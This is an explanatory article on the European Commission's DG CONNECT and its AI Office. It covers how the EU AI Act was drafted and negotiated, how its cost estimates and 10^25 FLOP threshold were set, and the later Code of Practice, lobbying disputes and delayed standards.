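# DG CONNECT: the European Commission department behind the AI Act and the AI Office

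## What DG CONNECT is, who runs it and where the AI Office sits

The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT, officially abbreviated DG CNECT) is the European Commission department for digital policy. The Commission is the executive of the European Union (EU). It proposes EU laws, manages the EU budget and polices companies directly in some fields, now including artificial intelligence (AI). DG CONNECT officials drafted the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. The department also contains the AI Office, the directorate that carries out the Commission's own tasks under that law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models able to do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

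A Directorate-General is roughly equivalent to a national ministry. Career civil servants staff it, and the most senior, the Director-General, runs it day to day and answers to a Commissioner, one of the 27 politicians who lead the Commission for a five-year term. DG CONNECT had 852 staff in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. That is about one in forty of the Commission's staff, which the European Commission's *Commission staff* page puts at around 33,000.

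DG CONNECT was previously called DG INFSO, for Information Society and Media, and before that DG XIII. Much of the department's early work was funding research on computing and telecommunications. It also wrote telecoms rules and took on media policy in January 2005. When DG CONNECT replaced DG INFSO on 1 July 2012, large staff cuts were planned and a substantial part of the old agenda was due to move to outside bodies from 2013. Enforcement has grown since then. Of the ten directorates on the organisation chart of January 2026, two police online platforms and a third is the AI Office. The other seven handle connectivity, emerging technologies such as chips and quantum computers, future networks, data, cybersecurity, media and the department's own administration.

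The two platform directorates are recent. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams*, reported the plan to split one directorate in two from 1 July 2025 and to strengthen the AI and cybersecurity teams at the same time. More changes may follow, because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has ordered a review of how the whole institution works. The Commission promises recommendations by the end of 2026.

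### How a draft becomes a law

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law, so a digital law usually begins in DG CONNECT. The instruction to start work comes from the President's programme or the Commission's yearly work plan. Officials then work on the proposal for a long time, largely on their own. They collect evidence, run a public consultation and draft the legal text alongside an impact assessment, which sets out the possible courses of action and estimates what each would cost and achieve.

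The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel of Commission officials and outside recruits, then reviews the impact assessment and gives an opinion. If the opinion is negative, the officials who drafted the assessment have to rewrite it. The board judges the quality of the analysis and has no say over the policy. If the Commission decides that a proposal is too urgent for an impact assessment, the board has none to review.

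Next the draft goes to the other departments for comment (inter-service consultation). The Legal Service comments on it, and departments such as those for justice or industry can object to anything that affects their policy areas. Officials settle most of these objections among themselves. The rest go to the Commissioners' cabinets (each Commissioner's small team of political advisers) and finally to the College, the 27 Commissioners meeting as a body, which adopts the proposal. A simple majority is enough, though the Commissioners seldom vote.

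At this point DG CONNECT loses control of the wording. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each draw up amendments. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in a trilogue, the closed negotiation that settles the final text, and both institutions must still vote for the result. The Commission has no vote, but its officials know the file better than almost anyone else in the room and often supply the compromise wording. The Commission also has some formal leverage. During the first two readings, the Council needs unanimity to adopt an amendment that the Commission opposes. The Commission can also withdraw its proposal, within limits that the EU's Court of Justice set in 2015.

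Politicians decide whether there will be a law and how much of the draft survives, but officials write the draft they work from. The officials' influence is easy to underrate, because a definition that nobody contests can pass through three institutions almost unchanged. But it has limits, since the rules on general-purpose AI models, which the AI Office now enforces, were not in the Commission's proposal. Once a law is in force, the department starts drafting again, because laws like the AI Act leave the guidelines and much of the secondary legislation to the Commission.

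### The people

Roberto Viola has been Director-General since 2015. He is an Italian electronic engineer who worked on satellite telecommunications at the European Space Agency. He later became Secretary-General of AGCOM, Italy's telecoms and media regulator, and joined DG CONNECT as deputy Director-General in 2012. Unlike any Commissioner, he was in charge for the whole period from the first draft of the AI Act to the start of the Commission's fining powers.

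In September 2024, a few weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Viola told Euronews, "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed" (Armangau, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*). He called the Act very comprehensive, wanted officials to apply it, and named the enforcement of existing digital rules as the priority "for the time being", so the headline makes him sound more of a deregulator than he was. His other priority was computing power for European start-ups and researchers. Fourteen months later, his department proposed postponing parts of the Act.

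*A woman alone at the helm*, a column signed Justus Lipsius (2026), said in April that Viola would step down during the year. On 1 October, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* was still quoting him as Director-General, on fibre networks. The column's larger complaint is that von der Leyen has been filling the top civil-service posts with her own people, including a former member of her cabinet at competition, a former deputy chief of staff at budget, a former adviser at climate, and close allies at trade and energy. It is an opinion piece with an agenda, but these appointments are relevant to who writes digital law, because the College appoints the Directors-General, and their staff, rather than the Commissioners, draft the first text of a law.

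From 2019 to 2024, two Commissioners shared digital policy. Margrethe Vestager, a Danish liberal who also ran competition policy, coordinated it as an Executive Vice-President. Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister and former head of the IT company Atos, oversaw DG CONNECT as Commissioner for the internal market. They presented the AI Act proposal together in April 2021. Breton resigned in September 2024 after a quarrel with von der Leyen, and Vestager left with the outgoing Commission that autumn. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish conservative who had been a government minister and then a member of the European Parliament, took over in December 2024 as Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, and remains in post. During her term, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that postponed and changed parts of the AI Act.

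Three officials below that level matter for what follows. Lucilla Sioli, an economist who joined the Commission in 1997, was director for AI and digital industry and has led the AI Office since June 2024. Kilian Gross ran AI policy development and coordination at DG CONNECT, then headed the AI Office's regulation unit, and later became the office's deputy director. He has since been promoted to director for enabling and emerging technologies. MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported the appointment in November 2025, and the January 2026 chart lists him in that post. Gabriele Mazzini, a lawyer, led the team that drafted the AI Act proposal. He has left the Commission and become a critic of the law.

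### The AI Office's legal position

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT's administrative structure, despite a name that suggests a separate agency. The Commission set it up there by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act was law. Parliament's version of the Act, from June 2023, provided for an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final text instead defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and adds that any reference to the office is a reference to the Commission.

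The office took shape that June. Euronews's Cynthia Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, described it as the restructuring of an existing AI unit, with effect from 16 June 2024, into five departments with 140 people, some 80 of whom the Commission had yet to recruit. ("Unit" is loose. In the Commission a unit is the layer below a directorate, and Sioli was already a director.) Four of the five had a head at once, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024):

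- Gross for regulation and compliance
- Cécile Huet for AI and robotics
- Martin Bailey for what the Commission calls AI for societal good
- Małgorzata Nikowska for innovation and policy coordination

The fifth, AI safety, did not, and the office also did not have its chief scientific adviser. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page now shows a sixth unit, for health and life science. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen has since told Parliament the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit.

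The AI Office has no management board and no legal personality, so it cannot sue or be sued. When its staff conclude that a company has broken the rules, the Commission makes the resulting decision. The College can delegate routine measures to a single Commissioner or a Director-General, but it is collectively responsible for everything the Commission decides. A company that wants to contest a fine takes the Commission to the EU courts. A case handler's work therefore has to pass through Sioli, Viola and then Virkkunen, who is a politician with a programme, before it can bind anyone.

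By comparison, the AI Act requires the national authorities that supervise most of its other parts to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. The Commission can reply that the EU treaties already forbid its members to take instructions from any government, and that its competition department has fined large companies for decades under the same arrangement. Speed was also a consideration, since a new agency would have needed its own seat, board and budget, while the Commission could convert Sioli's directorate in less than five months. This is a fair defence against the charge that a member state could put pressure on the AI Office, but it does not address the worry that pressure might come from Commissioners who put a trade deal or economic growth ahead of imposing a fine.

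### Funding AI and policing it

That worry is greater in DG CONNECT than it would be in most departments because the same people are also responsible for making AI succeed in Europe. According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page, the department's mission is to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies.

The funding comes mainly from two EU programmes for 2021 to 2027. Horizon Europe, the research programme, has about €93.5 billion, which DG CONNECT shares with many other departments. Digital Europe, which pays for putting technology to use, has a little over €8 billion. Part of this money goes into AI factories, which are public supercomputers with support staff where start-ups and researchers can train models. By April 2026 there were 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" for regional access, according to a Commission announcement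 reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

Gigafactories are larger sites, with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. They have been slower to arrive, and in June 2026 Virkkunen was still saying that the call for bids would open shortly, the Italian journalist Federica Meta reported in *Sovranità tecnologica, Virkkunen* (2026). The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, with about €1 billion behind it, aims to get smaller firms and key industries to use AI.

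The two jobs are combined well below the level of the Commissioner. According to her official biography, IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, Sioli is responsible for implementing the AI Act, for the Apply AI Strategy and for coordinating research and innovation in AI. (IHI is the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the EU and the health industry, and she sits on its governing board.) Judging by their names, only two of her six units, regulation and safety, mainly supervise. Gross, who had worked on the AI Act, now runs the directorate that supports the AI factories.

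The argument that this is a conflict of interest does not depend on anyone behaving badly. A European model developer could train its model on a subsidised supercomputer and then answer to the AI Office for that model. If the office found a serious breach, it would damage a company whose success its parent department counts as its own. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and Congress broke it up in 1974 after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of regulation. There is a small sign of a similar pull in Brussels on the AI Office's web page, where the Commission lists the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that changes the rules the office enforces, among initiatives "promoting the development and adoption of AI".

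The case for keeping both jobs together is that people who fund AI research and run computing programmes know what training a model costs, which evaluations are feasible and who in Europe can carry them out. A regulator cut off from that work would depend more on what companies choose to tell it. Virkkunen goes further and denies that the aims compete. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays her argument from that autumn that innovation-friendly regulation builds the trust on which innovation depends. That may well be true of rules in general, but it helps less with a particular case, where a fine or an order to withdraw a model costs one company money now, while everybody benefits from the trust later.

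The argument from knowledge is the better one, but it doesn't fully justify the present arrangement. It is a reason for the engineers who fund and the engineers who inspect to work close together and share what they know, which they could do under separate directors. The precedent of the competition department doesn't justify the arrangement either, because that department runs no programme to promote the companies it investigates.

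## How DG CONNECT wrote the AI Act and negotiated it

### The expert group and its red lines

The AI Act grew out of voluntary guidelines that carried no penalties. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer then at DG CONNECT, coordinated the group, which published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. Tech.co's *EU Announces Ethical AI Guidelines* lists their seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

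One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz, attacked the guidelines at once. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on their subject. According to his account in Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to draft red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then successfully pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole text. Company employees and trade associations held 26 of the group's 52 seats, and four members were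 ethicists.

Metzinger called this "ethics washing". According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies cultivate a debate about ethics to delay or avoid regulation. The group had delayed its discussion of legislation, breaking it off in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time.

But von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office, and her Commission proposed it in April 2021, with fines of up to 6% of a company's turnover. The proposal turned two of the four red lines into narrower bans: on social scoring by public authorities, and on live facial recognition by police, with exceptions. It required hidden AI to be disclosed, and it did not cover autonomous weapons because it left out military systems. Metzinger was right that the group had softened its text, but his fear that ethics would replace law proved wrong. In July 2021 he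 told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was exactly right.

He also complained that the group had cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, down to a footnote. The cut came after two members, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to resign over the section. His complaint looks stronger now, because in 2023 the EU's negotiators put a version of those risks into the Act.

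### The White Paper

Von der Leyen's Commission published a White Paper, a policy document for discussion, on 19 February 2020, within her first 100 days. It proposed binding requirements only for high-risk applications, meaning those where both the sector and the particular use were risky. Recruitment software counted as high-risk in every sector. Developers of other applications could apply for a voluntary quality label. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

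The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) reports that more than 1,250 stakeholders commented. In the questionnaire, 42% asked for a new law, another 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and 3% considered existing laws sufficient. DG CONNECT also hired consultants to read the 408 position papers submitted with the answers. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, found that respondents were most concerned about the definition of "high-risk". In at least 74 papers, respondents called it unclear or in need of work, and many thought two risk classes were too crude. Twenty-four papers called for a new EU agency for AI, and 14 opposed any new institution. Only 46 mentioned compliance costs, which became a subject of dispute a year later.

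### The 2021 proposal

Mazzini's team wrote the draft that the Commission adopted on 21 April 2021. It regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates lifts and toys. Product-safety laws of this type state in general terms what a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product, or pays an outside "notified body" to check it, then attaches the CE mark and may sell it throughout the EU. Authorities inspect products already on sale.

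The AI Act was meant to protect people from discrimination, but it had to take the form of a law about goods because the EU has broad powers to harmonise the rules of its internal market and no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* presents the Act as serving both the internal market and fundamental rights. Product rules suit the protection of rights imperfectly. An engineer can measure whether a lift's brakes hold, but there is no agreed test of whether a ranking of job applicants is fair. The 2021 draft also gave rejected applicants no right to complain.

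The proposal divides AI uses into four tiers. The top tier consists of banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. The second, high-risk systems, covers safety components of products that already need an outside check, as well as listed uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and migration. For the third, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, people must be told that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other uses, by far the largest group, face no new obligations.

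A program that ranks CVs for an employer, for example, is high-risk because the high-risk list names software for screening or filtering job applications. None of the bans covers it, though under the final text a version that read applicants' emotions from video interviews would be illegal. A system can fall under two tiers at once, so if the program includes a chatbot that questions applicants, the provider must also make sure they know they are talking to a machine. None of these rules would apply to a tool that only converted CVs into one file format.

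*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by the pro-industry Washington think tank ITIF, sets out what the company that sells the program must then do. It has to check its training data for problems such as a history of hiring mostly men. It has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logs, test for accuracy and security, explain the program's limits to the employer, and design it so that a recruiter can overrule the ranking. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written internal procedures for all these tasks. After that, it assesses its own compliance, registers the program in an EU database and keeps monitoring it once employers are using it. The employer must follow the instructions and supervise the results.

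DG CONNECT knew that the self-assessment is a weak point. The impact assessment states that checks by independent bodies would protect fundamental rights more effectively than internal ones. But Renda and colleagues found qualified bodies "in extremely short supply", so compulsory outside checks might have kept compliant products off the market because nobody was available to check them.

The negotiators later changed some details. Training data now has to be "free of errors" only as far as possible, and systems that perform a narrow procedural task can be exempted from the high-risk tier. A CV-ranking program does not qualify, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals.

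### What the law would cost

The impact assessment compared five options: a voluntary label, sector-specific laws, binding duties for high-risk AI only, the same duties plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, and binding duties for all AI. DG CONNECT chose the fourth. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put total compliance costs at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. Duties for all AI would have cost about €3 billion.

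These totals are based on a cost per system that officials took from the consultants' study and then reduced. Renda and colleagues had assumed a system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting five requirements.

| Requirement | Cost in the study | Treatment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation and records | €4,390 | Counted |
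| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out as normal business practice |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Moved to the user's costs |

Meeting all five requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The three that the Commission counted account for €10,780 of that. Officials subtracted about a third for work that companies would do anyway, which left €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% of the development cost. An outside check, where the law requires one, adds €3,000 to €7,500.

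The Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first version in December 2020. It asked DG CONNECT to justify its choice of the four prohibited practices and its high-risk list, and could not tell whether the fixed costs would shut out small companies. The board passed the second version in March 2021 but still complained that the report "does not clearly justify the presented cost levels". Both opinions appear in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021). The Commission adopted the proposal in April 2021.

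The published assessment shows how officials got from the study's figures to their own, but it is much weaker on how many systems would be high-risk. Officials estimated 5% to 15% and said they could not be precise because the legislator had not yet decided on the list. This is a strange excuse, since their own draft, published the same day, contained a list.

In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, gave a very different estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. He wrote that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the earlier study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending, although the main duties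 cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored what companies already do.

The study's tables support CEPS's account. The high estimate for all AI systems in the EU totals €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025. For high-risk systems alone, after the deduction for existing practice, it totals €2.4 billion. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% share behind the lower figure was arbitrary and that sectors worth 35% of the economy were exposed. But the law covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers tools that grade students or decide on admission, but not tools that set timetables. Even with Mueller's 35% share, the same table gives about €11 billion.

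His objection to the 10% figure had some merit. The German MEP Axel Voss also challenged it in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), and asked Parliament's researchers for a substitute assessment. In 2023, the appliedAI Institute in Munich assessed 106 business AI systems. It found 18% to be high-risk and could not classify another 40%. A share of 18% would nearly double the study's cost estimate but still leave it far below €31 billion.

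Mueller's objection about small companies is harder to dismiss. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and get a first product through, and €71,400 a year after that. The Commission left these costs out. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), its staff said that most companies making AI systems already have such a system and that including the cost would be "misleading". That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells CV-screening software and has never made a regulated product. The study's figures come largely from one expert on medical devices and include outside audits that the start-up would not need, so it should pay less, but still many times €7,000.

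Industry has kept using this number. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the technology industry's lobby in Brussels, cited €319,000 in March and credited it to the Commission's impact assessment. The figure is in fact the top of the consultants' range for a company with 50 employees.

### How general-purpose models got in

The 2021 proposal left out general-purpose AI models because it assigned systems to risk tiers according to the purpose their provider intended, and a model that can draft a contract or write software has no single purpose. A company that built a CV-screening tool on someone else's model would have had to meet every obligation itself, including those about training data it had never seen.

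In May 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the Council's French presidency proposed filling the gap with duties for general-purpose systems. The position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, would have applied the high-risk requirements to any such system that might be put to a high-risk use, and left the Commission to adapt the details later. Parliament, which voted on 14 June 2023, went further and wrote separate duties for "foundation models". Their developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and, if it generated content, publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. The two institutions also disagreed strongly about policing. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places outright, while the Council wanted more exceptions.

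The trilogues began the same evening. By late October the negotiators had more or less agreed on two layers of duties, light ones for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Then France, Germany and Italy objected, and technical talks broke down on 10 November. In a joint paper that month, the three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France had a model developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators answered that a small company using a model cannot fix defects that only the developer can see. That is the better argument, though it doesn't settle how heavy the developer's duties should be.

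DG CONNECT's drafting mattered most at this point. On 19 November 2023 the Commission circulated a compromise text that kept the two layers, replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", and gave codes of practice a central place. Most of that structure survived the final round, which opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December after some 36 hours of talks. The three governments got the codes they wanted, but only as a way to show compliance with legal duties that carry fines. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

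### The 10^25 threshold

The negotiators needed a test for the top layer of models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. They chose the amount of computation used in training, because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. If it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can change the threshold.

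A common estimate for training computation is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The smaller version, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

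When the negotiators settled on the threshold, the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The threshold also missed at least one capable model, V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and which matched Llama 3.1 405B on many tests. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its training computation at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Computation is therefore a fair first filter but a poor measure of danger, and much depends on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models below the threshold.

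Providers in the top layer have to test their models, secure them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists loss of human control among the systemic risks, much as Metzinger's deleted section had.

### Police, migration and national security

Rights groups, including European Digital Rights and Amnesty International, had campaigned for wider bans and were bitter about the result. Under the Act, police may use live facial recognition to look for certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The ban on predicting who will commit a crime covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban on emotion recognition protects employees and students, but not migrants at the border. Police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems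 in a non-public part of the database. The 2021 proposal had exempted only military systems, but the final Act also exempts AI used exclusively for national security, even if a private company runs it.

The governments defend the national security exemption by arguing that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. That is true, but it doesn't fully justify the exemption, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security when it places duties on private companies. Defenders of the policing rules have a stronger case. Before the Act, no EU law specifically banned live facial recognition. Now a judge or an independent authority must approve each use, a member state has to pass its own law before its police can start, and any state may set stricter rules. Data-protection law also still applies. The secret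 register has the weakest defence. Police can reasonably hide how a system works or where they point it, but it is difficult to see how publishing the mere existence of a system for assessing asylum claims would help anyone evade it.

### Mazzini's second thoughts

Since leaving the Commission, Mazzini has argued that lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models in a hurry after ChatGPT's release, and that these rules broke with his draft's principle of regulating uses. He has also argued that the finished law is too broad and too unclear for companies to apply with confidence.

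He is right about the hurry. The 10^25 threshold went from negotiating text to political agreement within weeks, and no impact assessment covered it. But his own team was responsible for much of the Act's breadth. The 2021 draft defined AI so widely that it included ordinary statistical methods, and the negotiators narrowed the definition. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* ridicules the requirement that every national authority have staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, data, fundamental rights and safety, and says a rush over ChatGPT cannot excuse it. That is correct, because most of the requirement was already in the 2021 draft. The older design would not have been simpler for everyone, since the start-up with the CV-screening tool would still have had to answer for a model that only the model's developer could examine.

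## How the rules were filled in and partly postponed

The AI Act leaves most of its technical detail to later documents. For example, it requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying how to test for them, and it requires a start-up that sells CV-screening software to make the program accurate without specifying how accurate. For general-purpose models, a Code of Practice and Commission guidelines filled much of this gap in July 2025, weeks before the duties they explain took effect. For high-risk systems, the European standards bodies had until April 2025 to supply the detail. By October 2026 they had published one standard, and the delay had become the main official reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

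### The Code of Practice

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply. DG CONNECT ran the process, and the Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the Code and lead four working groups. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. The experts missed the deadline, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

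Two of the Code's three chapters are for all providers. The transparency chapter is mostly a form for providers to describe their models. The copyright chapter requires signatories to adopt a written copyright policy, take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and give rights-holders a contact for complaints. Their web crawlers must not bypass paywalls and must obey the machine-readable signals websites use to refuse copying.

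The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, mostly those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A provider first writes a framework that explains how it will judge and control risk. For each model, it must then examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for other systemic risks. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the provider must add safeguards or withhold the model. It must also protect the model's parameters from theft.

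Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. After release, it must report serious incidents within two days if they seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, five if they involve a serious cybersecurity breach, ten if someone dies and fifteen if someone's health is seriously harmed.

The chapter's main weakness is that providers set their own limits. Outside evaluators must also test the model, but a provider can skip this if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exemption is sensible, but the second is harder to defend because the provider runs the search.

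In October 2026 DG CONNECT published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one of the chapter's ten commitments. The commitment requires a company to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), and the analysis adds a checklist for assigning them.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Europe's Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) and called the copyright provisions overreach.

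Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The latter objection is weak for the safety chapter, whose main duties are already in the Act. The Code does add deadlines in days, but it would be useless if it added no detail.

### Lobbying over the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with its German counterpart, LobbyControl. Their April 2025 report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, draws on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, including a confidential one in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The two groups found that model providers had met the experts in separate workshops, while most other participants were limited to plenary sessions and written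 comments.

Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, later reported that the same two groups were taking the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. They alleged conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Late that June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. In the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), authors' organisations called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry.

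The Commission replies that independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to many kinds of participant. It can also point to the Act, under which the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, while campaigners, academics and others "may support the process". This justifies separate meetings with the companies that have to carry out the tests, but not restricting the last round of talks to them.

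The drafts did become weaker in one important respect when the third made it optional for providers to consider risks to fundamental rights. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), campaigners objected that the Act requires providers to deal with all systemic risks, even where other companies also have duties to address them. Safety researchers also wanted outside testing with fewer exemptions. The final text partly met the campaigners' objection, since providers must at least look for risks to fundamental rights, but only the four listed dangers always need a full assessment.

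Industry was not satisfied with the final Code. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) quotes CCIA, a trade association of large technology companies, which said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden". Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the openness of the process but found that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. These barriers may have mattered as much as the private workshops, because a writers' union, unlike a company with a policy team in Brussels, usually can't answer a long technical draft in a few weeks.

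### Which models and companies count

On 18 July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the scope of the rules for general-purpose AI models. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law, but they do not bind the courts. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. An earlier version, published for comment in April, set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP.

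Under the formula for training computation, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens (10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13). This threshold is only an indicator, so a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that retrains all of that model's parameters on a billion tokens of legal documents uses 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the original computation. It would need more than five trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

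Under this test, nearly every company that adapts a model avoids becoming the provider of a general-purpose model, and a company that exceeds the threshold is responsible only for its own changes. The drawback is that removing a model's safety training takes very little computation, so a company that did this and put the result on the market would not count as a provider either.

### The missing standards

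A harmonised standard turns a general requirement into procedures and tests. Once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Code of Practice does not have this effect. By October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models.

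On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one that August.

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements that no existing standard covered. For example, many international standards help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act covers risks to the people affected by the organisation's products.

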